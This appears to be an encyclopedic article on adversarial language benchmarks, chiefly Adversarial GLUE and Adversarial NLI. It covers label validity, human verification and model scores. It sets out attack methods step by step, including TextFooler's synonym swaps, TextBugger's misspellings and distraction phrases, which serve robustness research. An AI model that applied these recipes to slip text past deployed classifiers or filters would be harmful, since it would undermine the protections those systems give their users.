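# Adversarial GLUE and human-verified adversarial language benchmarks: small checked test sets against large automated ones

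## Adversarial examples in language and what makes one valid

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or written so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. In language, the input is a text, such as a film review, a question or a pair of sentences. An adversarial language benchmark is a fixed collection of such texts, each with its correct answer. Researchers use it to test how well a model's performance holds up when someone has tampered with the wording.

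### GLUE and five of its tasks

Much of this work starts from GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) gathered nine English-language tasks from existing datasets and set up a website where developers upload a model's answers and get back a score for each task and an average. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) noted that large language models had surpassed human performance on a range of such tasks, and tested how much of that performance remained when the wording was altered. They attacked five of the nine tasks and left out some of the others for practical reasons. For example, no well-defined automatic attack existed for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

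The table gives one unaltered item of each kind. The film-review sentence comes from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, and the rest come from *Adversarial GLUE*.

| Task | What the model must decide | Example | Correct answer | Training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "the acting is amateurish" | negative | 67,000 |
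| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "What people who you've never met have influenced your life the most?", paired with a question about which strangers influenced it most | equivalent | 364,000 |
| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | A woman flings back one side of her coat to show a badge. "The coat that she wore was long enough to cover her knees." | neutral | 393,000 |
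| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?", with a sentence that breaks off just before the figure | no | 105,000 |
| RTE | Does one text entail another, yes or no? | Bacteria mutate faster than people can develop new antibiotics. "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics." | entailment | 2,500 |

All five are classification tasks, so the model picks its answer (the label) from a short list. Scoring is easy if the recorded label is correct.

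### The model's answer changes and the correct answer does not

An adversarial example starts from a text x that a model f labels correctly, so f(x) = y, where y is the correct label. An attack is a procedure, usually a program, that alters x to produce a candidate x′. The candidate is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y but a careful reader would still give x′ the label y.

Checking whether the model's answer has changed takes one run of the model. Whether the correct answer has changed depends on how readers understand the text, and the formal definitions are loose on this point. Asthana and colleagues require f(x′) ≠ f(x) and add that "ideally" the changes are small enough for a human to label both texts the same way. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, instead require Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim is a computed similarity score and ε is a threshold that the attacker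 picks. Researchers therefore often call any altered text that flips a model's answer "adversarial", whether or not a person has looked at it. An example is *valid* if its recorded label is the one careful readers would give.

The idea of adversarial examples came from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a quick method that finds, for every pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error, then moves the pixel a tiny step ε in that direction. The new image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original image and L is the model's error. In their demonstration ε was .007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image encoding. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the best-known result, a panda that the model classifies as a gibbon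 after a change no viewer would notice. If ε is small enough that the eye can't detect the change, the picture still shows a panda, so no one needs to check that the original label is still correct.

An attack on images can cap how far each pixel value moves, but text has no such cap because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, observe that all changes to text are perceptible, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, make the same point about any two different sequences of text. A visible change is harmless if the correct answer stays the same, but the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that changing one word sometimes changes a sentence's meaning drastically,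 and that an attack defeats its purpose if the correct output changes along with the model's. Each edit therefore has to be checked for whether it preserves the meaning, which a program can only estimate.

### How a word-substitution attack works

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, an attack that relies on such estimates. Both Adversarial GLUE and the Text Classification Attack Benchmark use it. The attack needs no access to the model's internals. It submits texts and reads the predicted label and the model's confidence in that label.

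1. *Rank the words.* TextFooler deletes each word in turn, resubmits the text and notes how far confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the answer, it adds the rise in confidence for the new label to that word's score. It then sets aside function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would wreck the grammar.
2. *Collect near-synonyms.* For the top-ranked word it looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words close together. A candidate must reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.
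3. *Check the part of speech.* A noun may replace only a noun, and so on.
4. *Check the sentence.* TextFooler inserts each surviving candidate, converts the old and new versions of the sentence into vectors with a separate model (the Universal Sentence Encoder), and drops any candidate whose similarity score does not clear ε.
5. *Stop or continue.* If one or more candidates flip the model's answer, it keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers confidence in the correct label the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

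This procedure cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. It changed 16.7% of the words and sent the model 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop came from ranking the words, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random.

### "The acting is amateurish"

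Asthana and colleagues give a simple example of a valid adversarial attack. A model classified the review "the acting is amateurish" as negative with 63.7% confidence. An attack that introduces spelling mistakes changed the last word to "amateirish", and the model switched to positive with 82.1% confidence. The example is valid because any reader would still understand the review as negative, so the model's new answer is wrong.

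A different attack, IGA, which uses an evolutionary method to search for word replacements, produced "the acting is enthusiastic". The model again switched to positive, with 62.3% confidence, but this time it was right. The attack had changed the sentence's meaning to positive, while its recorded label was still negative.

A program that checks only the model's answer counts both texts as successes. If both go into a test set with the label "negative", a model that understands English perfectly scores one out of two, while a model that answers "negative" to everything scores two. Invalid examples make models that understand the text look less robust than they are, and can reward models that ignore it.

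IGA requires the replacement to lie close to the original in word-vector space, but words that fill the same slots in sentences tend to end up close together, including adjectives of praise and blame. This is how "enthusiastic" gets past the similarity limit. To reduce the problem, TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. In building Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues filtered antonyms out of another attack, BERT-ATTACK, because BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms when it fills in a blank. Such fixes are incomplete. Morris and colleagues found a TextFooler output in which a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

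### Label, meaning, grammar and naturalness

Asking whether a text stayed the same combines several questions. Morris and colleagues separate some of them using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, while replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar but preserves the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" preserves both, but a reader may well suspect that someone has altered the text.

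Label preservation requires only that the correct answer stay the same, so it is usually a weaker requirement than any of these. One QQP item in Adversarial GLUE replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which people you have never met have influenced your life the most. The change makes the sentence odd and shifts its meaning, but human annotators still matched it with its duplicate, and the item stayed in the benchmark. Occasionally, label preservation is the stricter requirement. Morris and colleagues imagine a task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

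The same edit can preserve the correct label in one task and change it in another. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". Their attack may change "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis. The premise then no longer settles whether the hypothesis is true, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. The same swap would rarely change the correct label of a film review.

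An example's use determines which of these properties it needs. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ask for naturalness as well as validity because they consider attackers whose texts must get past a filter and then work on people. Readers can recognize a phishing email by its awkward English, and hate speech that no longer reads as hateful has little effect. A test set needs correct labels, because its score depends on comparing the model's answers with them, but its text need not be natural. The misspelling "amateirish" is unnatural but still a good test item. Wang and colleagues took this view in Adversarial GLUE and kept items with typos and broken grammar as long as annotators agreed on the label. Few people may ever write such sentences, which is a fair reason to question the items' relevance but not the accuracy of the scores.

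### Success rate, transfer and agreement

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly answered texts for which the attack makes the model answer wrongly:

attack success rate = (texts the model got right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (texts it got right before)

For TextFooler against BERT on film reviews, the accuracies above give (86.0 − 11.5) ÷ 86.0, or about 87% (computed from the published figures). The formula does not account for whether the alteration changes the correct answer, so an attack that replaced every "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" could reach 100% even if it turned negative reviews into positive ones.

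A success rate describes an attack on one particular model. A benchmark has to work on models that its builders never saw, so it relies on transfer, which happens when an example made to fool one model (the surrogate model) also fools another (the tested model). Jin and colleagues found that transfer varied considerably. BERT's accuracy on long film reviews fell only from 90.9% to 87.9% when the reviews were altered to fool an older type of network. On short inference items altered to fool BERT, another model, ESIM, fell from 86.5% to 54.6%. Mislabelled examples transfer best of all, because if "the acting is enthusiastic" is labelled "negative", every model that classifies it correctly will be marked wrong. Good transfer can therefore mean either that an example exposes a weakness many models share or that its label is wrong.

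When people do the checking, researchers usually report how far they agreed as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. κ is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can be low even when most annotators agree. With five annotators and two equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.5. If every item splits four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs agree on each item, and κ is 0.2. If half the items are unanimous and the rest split four to one, κ rises to 0.6. *Adversarial GLUE* follows the convention that values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Wang and colleagues reported a κ of 0.73 for six language researchers who labelled a sample of unattacked but deliberately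 tricky inference items for the original GLUE.

Kappa measures agreement among annotators and does not involve the recorded label. If five annotators all call "the acting is enthusiastic" positive, they agree perfectly, but a recorded label of "negative" is still wrong. A validity check therefore has to cover both whether annotators agree with each other and whether they agree with the recorded label.

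### The price of checking

Such a check requires paying several people to read every candidate. Asthana and colleagues call this kind of annotation expensive and say that it tends to produce small datasets. They cite Adversarial GLUE, whose test set has 4,978 items; their own collection, built for recognising attacks rather than ranking models, has about 1.5 million. A small set gives a noisier score and leaves few items for studying any single attack on any single task. A large unchecked set removes most of that noise, but it includes all the mislabelled items that the programs produce, and generating more items by the same method does not lower their share. The choice between the two kinds of benchmark depends on which error is larger in practice and how much checking it takes to reduce the wrong labels.

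## How Adversarial GLUE was built and what it found

Wang and colleagues built a small, checked set of adversarial examples. They gathered the examples from 14 sources, a mix of attack programs and other researchers' earlier collections. They cut down the programs' output with two automatic filters, then had five people read each remaining candidate.

### Source texts and attacks

The team built Adversarial GLUE from items in GLUE's development sets, which are labelled data that developers use to check a model before submitting it for scoring. They used the whole set for SST-2 (872 sentences) and RTE (277 pairs), and drew samples of 1,000 for QQP, QNLI and MNLI, whose sets are much larger. MNLI has a "matched" development set, which covers the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, which covers other genres.

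Five attacks change individual words:

- *TextBugger* misspells important words by inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters, or substituting a neighbouring key or a look-alike character. It turned "huge" into "hu ge".
- *TextFooler*, described above, substitutes near-synonyms, such as "torso" for "chest". For film reviews, the team raised its similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.8.
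- *BERT-ATTACK* blanks out an important word and has BERT propose 48 replacements that fit the context. In the MNLI item about the badge, it replaced "coat" with "sleeve".
- *SememePSO* finds replacements in HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into small units called sememes. It then looks for the best combination with a swarm search, in which 60 trial solutions move around and drift towards the best ones found so far.
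- *CompAttack*, the team's own program, combines the other methods and needs access to the model's internals. It minimises ‖e\*‖ + c · g(x′), where e\* is the change to the word vectors, g measures how far the altered text x′ is from fooling the model, and c sets the balance between the two. It changed "bubble" to "bybble".

Three more attacks change a sentence's syntax. SCPN is a paraphrasing model that rewrites a sentence to fit one of ten common structures. T3 converts a sentence into a vector using its syntax tree, alters the vector and converts it back into text. AdvFever applies 23 hand-written templates that should preserve meaning, though the results can be hard to read. For example, it changed a review that began "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun" to begin "There exists a lot more fun than the film".

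Two simple methods add distracting text. One appends a phrase such as "and true is true" to the second sentence of a pair, and the other inserts a random web address or user name. The team did not use them on QQP because extra text in one question might affect whether two questions mean the same thing.

The last four sources are human-crafted examples from earlier projects. CheckList uses templates to test negation and the order of events, as in "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." StressTest has inference problems about numbers. AdvSQuAD pairs a question with a sentence that resembles an answer. For example, the question "What day was the Super Bowl played on?" comes with the date of an event called the Champ Bowl. ANLI contains inference problems that people wrote to fool a model.

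### Three surrogate models and two automatic filters

Wang and colleagues used three surrogate models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept a candidate example made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. This filter favours weaknesses that the three models share, though they all come from the same family.

A second filter, for fidelity, was meant to keep the altered text close to the original. For word-level attacks, the team discarded any candidate with more than 15% of its words changed. For attacks on syntax, they scored candidates with BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the vectors that BERT assigns to their words, and kept the highest-scoring ones from each attack.

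The 15% limit on changed words is a crude test of whether an attack preserves meaning. Changing one word in a six-word review alters 16.7% of it, so no review of six words or fewer could enter the benchmark through a word-level attack. The valid example "the acting is amateirish" changes one word in four and would have failed, while an antonym swapped into a twenty-word review would pass. The automatic and human filters together removed about nine in ten successful attacks, but they removed most of these before anyone read them, so that share can't be taken as the share of invalid examples.

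### The human filter

The team recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a hundred tried out for each GLUE task. They read instructions with at least two examples of each label, then answered 20 unaltered items, seeing the correct answer after each one. Workers qualified if they got at least 17 of the 20 (85%) right. Seventy qualified for SST-2, but only 33 for MNLI.

Qualified workers judged candidates in batches of ten, all from the same attack. Five workers labelled each candidate, and it stayed in only if at least four chose the original label.

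Few items pass the four-of-five rule by luck. If all five workers guessed, an item would pass about 19% of the time on a task with two labels and about 5% of the time on MNLI, which has three (both figures computed). The rule also discards sound items. Wang and colleagues tested the qualified workers on another 100 unaltered items per task, and the average worker matched GLUE's label on 89.2% of SST-2 items but only 80.4% of MNLI items. If workers made mistakes independently, about a quarter of unaltered MNLI items would fail the rule, against 9% on SST-2 (computed). The surviving MNLI items are therefore probably clearer than MNLI items in general.

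Agreement on the remaining items is partly due to the filter, which kept only items on which at least four of the five annotators agreed. Even so, Fleiss' kappa averaged only 0.44 on the remaining QNLI items. With two labels, that corresponds to annotators agreeing unanimously on roughly three items in ten and splitting four to one on the rest (computed). The team also reports human accuracy of 85% to 92%, depending on the task, measured by comparing one randomly chosen annotator's answer with the majority's. Because of the filter, the expected accuracy can't fall below 80%, so it is not an independent human score to compare with the models' scores.

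Some doubtful items passed the filter. Wang and colleagues print a QQP example that began as two questions about learning mixed martial arts, one at age 26 and the other at 24. SCPN rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now give the same age, and many readers would call them duplicates, but the recorded label is still "not equivalent". One item isn't enough to estimate the error rate, but it shows that five readers and a strict rule don't guarantee a correct label.

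### What went into the test set

To merge the sources, the team calculated the average number of items each attack had contributed after filtering, then sampled about that many from each of the distraction and human-crafted sources. They split the GLUE source texts nine to one. Altered versions of the larger part went into the test set, and the rest became a public development set. They split the human-crafted items in the same ratio. The counts below come from Wang and colleagues, and the development figures come from their public release of the data.

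| Task | Word-level | Syntax | Distraction | Human-crafted | Test items | Public development items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 731 | 211 | 320 | 158 | 1,420 | 148 |
| QQP | 320 | 37 | 0 | 65 | 422 | 78 |
| QNLI | 453 | 159 | 219 | 137 | 968 | 148 |
| RTE | 168 | 48 | 88 | 0 | 304 | 81 |
| MNLI | 874 | 217 | 386 | 387 | 1,864 | 283 |
| Total | 2,546 | 672 | 1,013 | 747 | 4,978 | 738 |

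The total overstates the variety of the texts, because several attacks could alter the same source text. The 1,262 altered film-review sentences in the test set come from at most about 785 originals (computed from the nine-to-one split).

The 1,760 distraction and human-crafted items never went through the five-reader filter. They make up about 35% of the test set (computed) and 41% of its MNLI items, so "human-verified" in the strict sense describes about two-thirds of Adversarial GLUE. Wang and colleagues considered the filter unnecessary for these items because they are valid by definition or because people had already checked them in the earlier projects. Adding "and true is true" can't change whether one sentence follows from another, but if GLUE's label for the source text was wrong, the distraction item keeps the wrong label. A word-level item with the same fault would have had to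 get past five readers. The risk is real on MNLI, where the majority vote of qualified workers matched GLUE's label on only 85 of 100 unaltered items.

At first the team kept the test set hidden. Developers uploaded their model to a server, which ran it on the test items and returned the scores. A news item on the Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) website announces the test set's release, with detailed annotations, on 25 January 2024, although a statement that the test set is not public remains on the same page. Web data used to train models since then may include the test items and their labels.

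### Scores in 2021

Adversarial GLUE uses the same training data and metrics as GLUE, so a developer can train a model once and score it on both. Wang and colleagues did this for six standard models of the time and four "robust" variants. The overall score weights the five tasks equally, so RTE's 304 items count as much as MNLI's 1,864. The GLUE scores below average the same five tasks on unaltered development items.

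| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | Drop | Same base model as a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 | no |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 | no |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 | no |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 | yes |
| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 | yes |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 | yes |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 | yes |
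| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 | no |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 | yes |
| SMART (BERT) | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 | yes |

All ten models scored more than 30 points lower on Adversarial GLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA, which had the best GLUE score, fell from 93.16 to 41.69, while DeBERTa, the top model on Adversarial GLUE, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. The drop reflects both the alterations and a change in the problems themselves, since most of the test set consists of altered GLUE items but the human-crafted part contains new and often harder problems.

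BERT scored below random guessing on all five tasks, which is less damning than it sounds because the filtered items were chosen for having fooled three BERT-type models, which would score zero on them. The BERT and RoBERTa in the table are fresh copies that the team trained from different random starting points, and the new RoBERTa answered between 50% and 60% of the word-level items correctly. That is a poor result on tasks with two or three possible answers, but it also means that many of the items exploited quirks of one particular training run.

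The robust variants come from training methods that add small disturbances to a model's word vectors, or otherwise discourage it from reacting to small changes in the input. SMART raised RoBERTa's average by 3.50 points according to the published scores (the accompanying text gives 3.71), and FreeLB raised it by 0.26, but InfoBERT lowered it by 4.17 and SMART lowered BERT's by 3.39. FreeLB did much better than ordinary RoBERTa on the CheckList and AdvSQuAD items but trailed it on four of the five word-level attacks, so its small gain did not come from better resistance to altered words.

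A later attempt by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, did slightly better. They argued that the usual disturbances fool a model's last layer, which picks the label, but barely affect the encoder beneath it, which represents the text. They continued DeBERTa's pretraining with disturbances chosen to shift the encoder's output as well. In March 2022, their model set a new record on the test set, scoring 61.1 against 59.1 for ordinary DeBERTa. Those averages include two scores each for MNLI and QQP; under the original formula, the rise is from 60.86 to 62.49. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.5% on QQP but fell from 78.9% to 72.0% on RTE. The last entry on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard, from July 2022, scored 65.45.

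### Which items were hardest

Wang and colleagues also broke the scores down by type of item in a diagnostic report. The last column below is the mean over all ten models, computed from their figures.

| Kind of item | Test items | Five-reader filter | BERT | DeBERTa | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms (TextFooler) | 431 | yes | 42.0 | 65.1 | 54.9 |
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | yes | 32.0 | 74.9 | 54.3 |
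| Context (BERT-ATTACK) | 324 | yes | 45.2 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Knowledge base (SememePSO) | 496 | yes | 45.9 | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| Combined (CompAttack) | 362 | yes | 33.9 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Syntax | 672 | yes | 44.9 | 57.4 | 50.2 |
| Distraction | 1,013 | no | 24.2 | 47.2 | 36.4 |
| CheckList | 303 | no | 16.3 | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| StressTest (numbers) | 194 | no | 23.2 | 52.1 | 30.6 |
| ANLI | 193 | no | 13.5 | 22.8 | 19.3 |
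| AdvSQuAD | 57 | no | 10.5 | 54.4 | 39.1 |

The team conclude that models are most vulnerable to human-crafted examples, which they attribute to complex language such as negation, numerical reasoning and pronouns that refer back to earlier words. That is plausible, and ANLI in particular was hard for every model. But the scores in the table also divide exactly by whether the items went through the human filter. The kinds of item that went through it average between 50 and 58, and the kinds that skipped it average between 19 and 40.

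Several things besides harder language could produce that pattern. The filter removes items that people find difficult or ambiguous, which probably makes the remaining ones easier for models too. Wrong labels in the unfiltered items would lower the scores of good models. The mix of tasks also differs, since the ANLI and StressTest items all belong to MNLI, where guessing gets only a third right. The AdvSQuAD items all have the same correct answer, "not answered", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. SMART (BERT) got one of the 57 right, which mostly reflects a strong bias toward predicting "answered". Having five readers check the unfiltered items would separate some of these explanations, but the team did not do so.

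The differences among word-level attacks are small by comparison. Wang and colleagues call typos and SememePSO's replacements the most effective, but CompAttack's items were a little harder than either when averaged across the ten models. Accuracy on typos varied the most between models. DeBERTa did better on them than on any other kind of item, while BERT got fewer than a third right.

### How the surrogates affect the ranking

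Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, pointed out that when test items are chosen because certain surrogate models fail on them, a new model can top the benchmark by making different mistakes from the surrogates, because the items that would expose its own mistakes never entered the test. Skills that the surrogates have already mastered also tend to drop out of the test, even if the task depends on them.

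Wang and colleagues replied that careful curation solves the problem. They cited ELECTRA, which was pretrained differently from the surrogates and still scored below RoBERTa on average. But ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, and its low average comes entirely from MNLI (14.62% on the matched items and 20.22% on the mismatched ones) and RTE (23.03%). These scores are far below chance, even though ELECTRA played no part in selecting the items. Reversing all of its answers on RTE would have raised its score to 76.97%, close to DeBERTa's 78.95%. ELECTRA may have a real weakness on these tasks, or the order of the labels may have differed between training and scoring. The published figures fit both explanations, so they only weakly support the claim that the items transfer equally well to all kinds of model.

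Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias directly. For each of 18 models, they took ordinary test items from four datasets, including MNLI, and removed those that simple classifiers could answer using the model's internal representation of the text. Filtering with one of the strongest models pushed every model below 45% on MNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%. It also changed the models' ranking substantially. Models that shared a base with the filtering model usually fell several places and never rose.

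The 2021 scores on Adversarial GLUE fit this pattern. The top three models, DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5, all have a different base from the surrogates. T5 scored a point below RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points above it on Adversarial GLUE. T5 may well be more robust, but RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage because other copies of it had helped select the test items. Requiring an item to fool three surrogates would reduce this disadvantage more if the three came from different model families.

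Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models left more items on which human annotators disagreed. The four-of-five rule removes most such items from the part of Adversarial GLUE it covers. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a supplement to GLUE and suggest that developers report both scores, which partly addresses Bowman and Dahl's concern about missing skills.

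### Edits that people make

The construction of Adversarial GLUE shows which machine-generated edits fooled three models while five readers still agreed on the label, but not how often people would meet such edits outside a laboratory or what a person would do to get a text past a model.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tested whether people write the altered spellings that TextBugger generates. TextBugger is the source of the largest group of word-level items in Adversarial GLUE. They had it generate every variant it could of a set of offensive words, then searched for those variants in online comments. For five common insults, at least 50 different Reddit users had written 51.6% of the variants. For a longer list of over 3,000 words, only 7.1% of the variants appeared anywhere in 34 million comments on news sites. People's own alterations were more inventive.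 They wrote "democRATs" to add an insult, stretched "dirty" to "dirrrty", and hyphenated "depression" as "de-pres-sion". Commenters have a reason to disguise offensive words, so the results may not carry over to film reviews or questions on Quora. But they suggest that a model's score on the typo items is a poor guide to how well it would handle spellings that people invent.

For whole-word replacements, the gap between people and programs seems to be smaller. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier by swapping words under constraints similar to those on the attack programs, and other crowdworkers rated the results. In most comparisons, the human and machine versions did not differ significantly in rated naturalness, although the human ones had fewer grammatical errors than those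 from most attacks. Some of the awkwardness of word-level examples may therefore come from having to swap single words, a constraint that an attacker free to rewrite the whole sentence does not face.

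## Test sets written by people to fool a model

An attack program changes parts of an existing text, while people can write new items from scratch and adapt to what a model gets wrong. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write items while a live model answers them, and researchers keep the items that fool it. The live model serves the same purpose as the surrogate model in an automated attack. Items written by people need checking just as much as automated ones, because if a writer mislabels a sentence, a model that answers correctly will seem to have been fooled.

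### Adversarial NLI

The best-known collection of this kind is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which supplied some of the human-crafted items in Adversarial GLUE. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task in MNLI. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected the items as follows:

1. A writer sees a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label, such as "entailment".
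2. The writer composes a hypothesis for which that label is correct.
3. The live model answers, and the writer sees how probable it considers each label. If the model gets the label right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds.
4. If the model gets it wrong, the writer explains why.
5. Two other people label the item without writing anything themselves. If both choose the target label, the item passes. If they split, a third person decides. The team discarded items without agreement. If the checkers agreed on a different label from the writer's, the item could only go into the training data.

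One premise was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis was "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model answered "neutral", but the writer and both checkers chose "entailment".

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, with a stronger live model each time. Round 1 used BERT, trained on MNLI and an older inference dataset, SNLI. For rounds 2 and 3 they trained several copies of RoBERTa, adding the items from earlier rounds to the training data. They picked a copy at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit one copy's quirks. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and round 3 added passages from news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

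| Round | Live model | Training items | Development items | Test items | Fooled the model, before checking | Fooled the model, confirmed | Mean tries | Mean seconds per confirmed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 100,459 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |
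| All | | 162,865 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 18.5% | 9.5% | 5.7 | 283 |

The development and test sets contain only confirmed items that fooled the model. The training set also includes items that the model got right, which nobody checked.

In round 1, 38% of the items that seemed to fool the model failed the check, and in rounds 2 and 3 about half did (computed from the table). Confirmed successes fell from 18% to 9% of everything written, while unconfirmed ones fell only from 11% to 9%. Writers find fewer real mistakes when the model is better, but they still make slips and choose debatable labels at nearly the same rate. Without checking, the share of doubtful labels in such a test set would therefore grow as models improve.

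The check was more lenient than the one for Adversarial GLUE. If the checkers guessed at random, about 26% of items would pass, compared with 5% of MNLI items under the four-of-five rule (both computed). Fleiss' kappa among the writer and the first two checkers was between 0.68 and 0.72 on the development and test items. Given the rules for keeping items, this means both checkers agreed with the writer on about 70% of items and one disagreed on the rest (computed). An expert reviewed 500 development items from each round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

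Labels can also go out of date. One premise describes a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The writer and both checkers chose "entailment", which was right in 2019. A model that works out the films' ages correctly in 2026 will give an answer that doesn't match the recorded label.

Nie and colleagues report how long writers took on average. At those rates, writing the 6,400 development and test items took about 500 hours (computed), not counting the checkers' time. They paid writers more as the rounds got harder and added a bonus for each example confirmed to have fooled the model.

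The expert also recorded what kind of reasoning each item needed. Numerical reasoning, mostly about dates and ages, was needed for 38% of the round 1 sample but only 10% of the round 3 sample in the published table (the accompanying text gives 17%). More than half the items in every round relied on outside facts or further reasoning. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later coded all three development sets by hand in finer detail in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020).

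The scores on ANLI's later rounds are hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the inference data they had, including ANLI's training items, and it scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version trained and tested on the hypotheses alone scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Both versions beat the 33% expected from guessing, but reading the premise barely helped. The team concluded that the items were too hard for the models of the time. The small difference also means that most of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing could have come from patterns in how people phrase hypotheses.

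### Dynabench and adversarial question answering

Nie and colleagues suggested that researchers could keep adding rounds for as long as models improve. *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform for this, an open-source website where people write items against current models over successive rounds for each of several language tasks. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs uploaded models itself, so that scores no longer depend on what developers report. The service also lets visitors try a submitted model in real time. *Dynatask* (2022) introduced a software library for setting up new tasks on the platform.

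Adding rounds keeps a benchmark difficult but makes its scores harder to compare over time. A model that gets 50% on round 3 of ANLI may well be better than one that gets 60% on round 1, because the round 3 writers had to fool a stronger model.

Bartolo and colleagues applied the method to question answering in *Beat the AI* (2020). In their task, a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. Its answer can be partly right, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding when a question had fooled it. The usual measure is F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in the recorded one:

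F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

Here p is the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the recorded answer, and r is the share of the words in the recorded answer that appear in the model's answer. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as fooling the model if F1 was below 40%.

Both the live model and the sources of the passages had changed by the third of ANLI's successive rounds. Bartolo and colleagues instead collected three separate sets, against an older network called BiDAF, against BERT and against RoBERTa, which makes it easier to see how the choice of live model affects the items. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested ELECTRA, which had not been used to collect any of the three sets. It gave the exact answer to 22.4% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15.7% of those written against BERT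 and 8.2% of those written against RoBERTa. Stronger live models led people to write questions that were also harder for a model not used in collecting them.

### Adversarial data as training material

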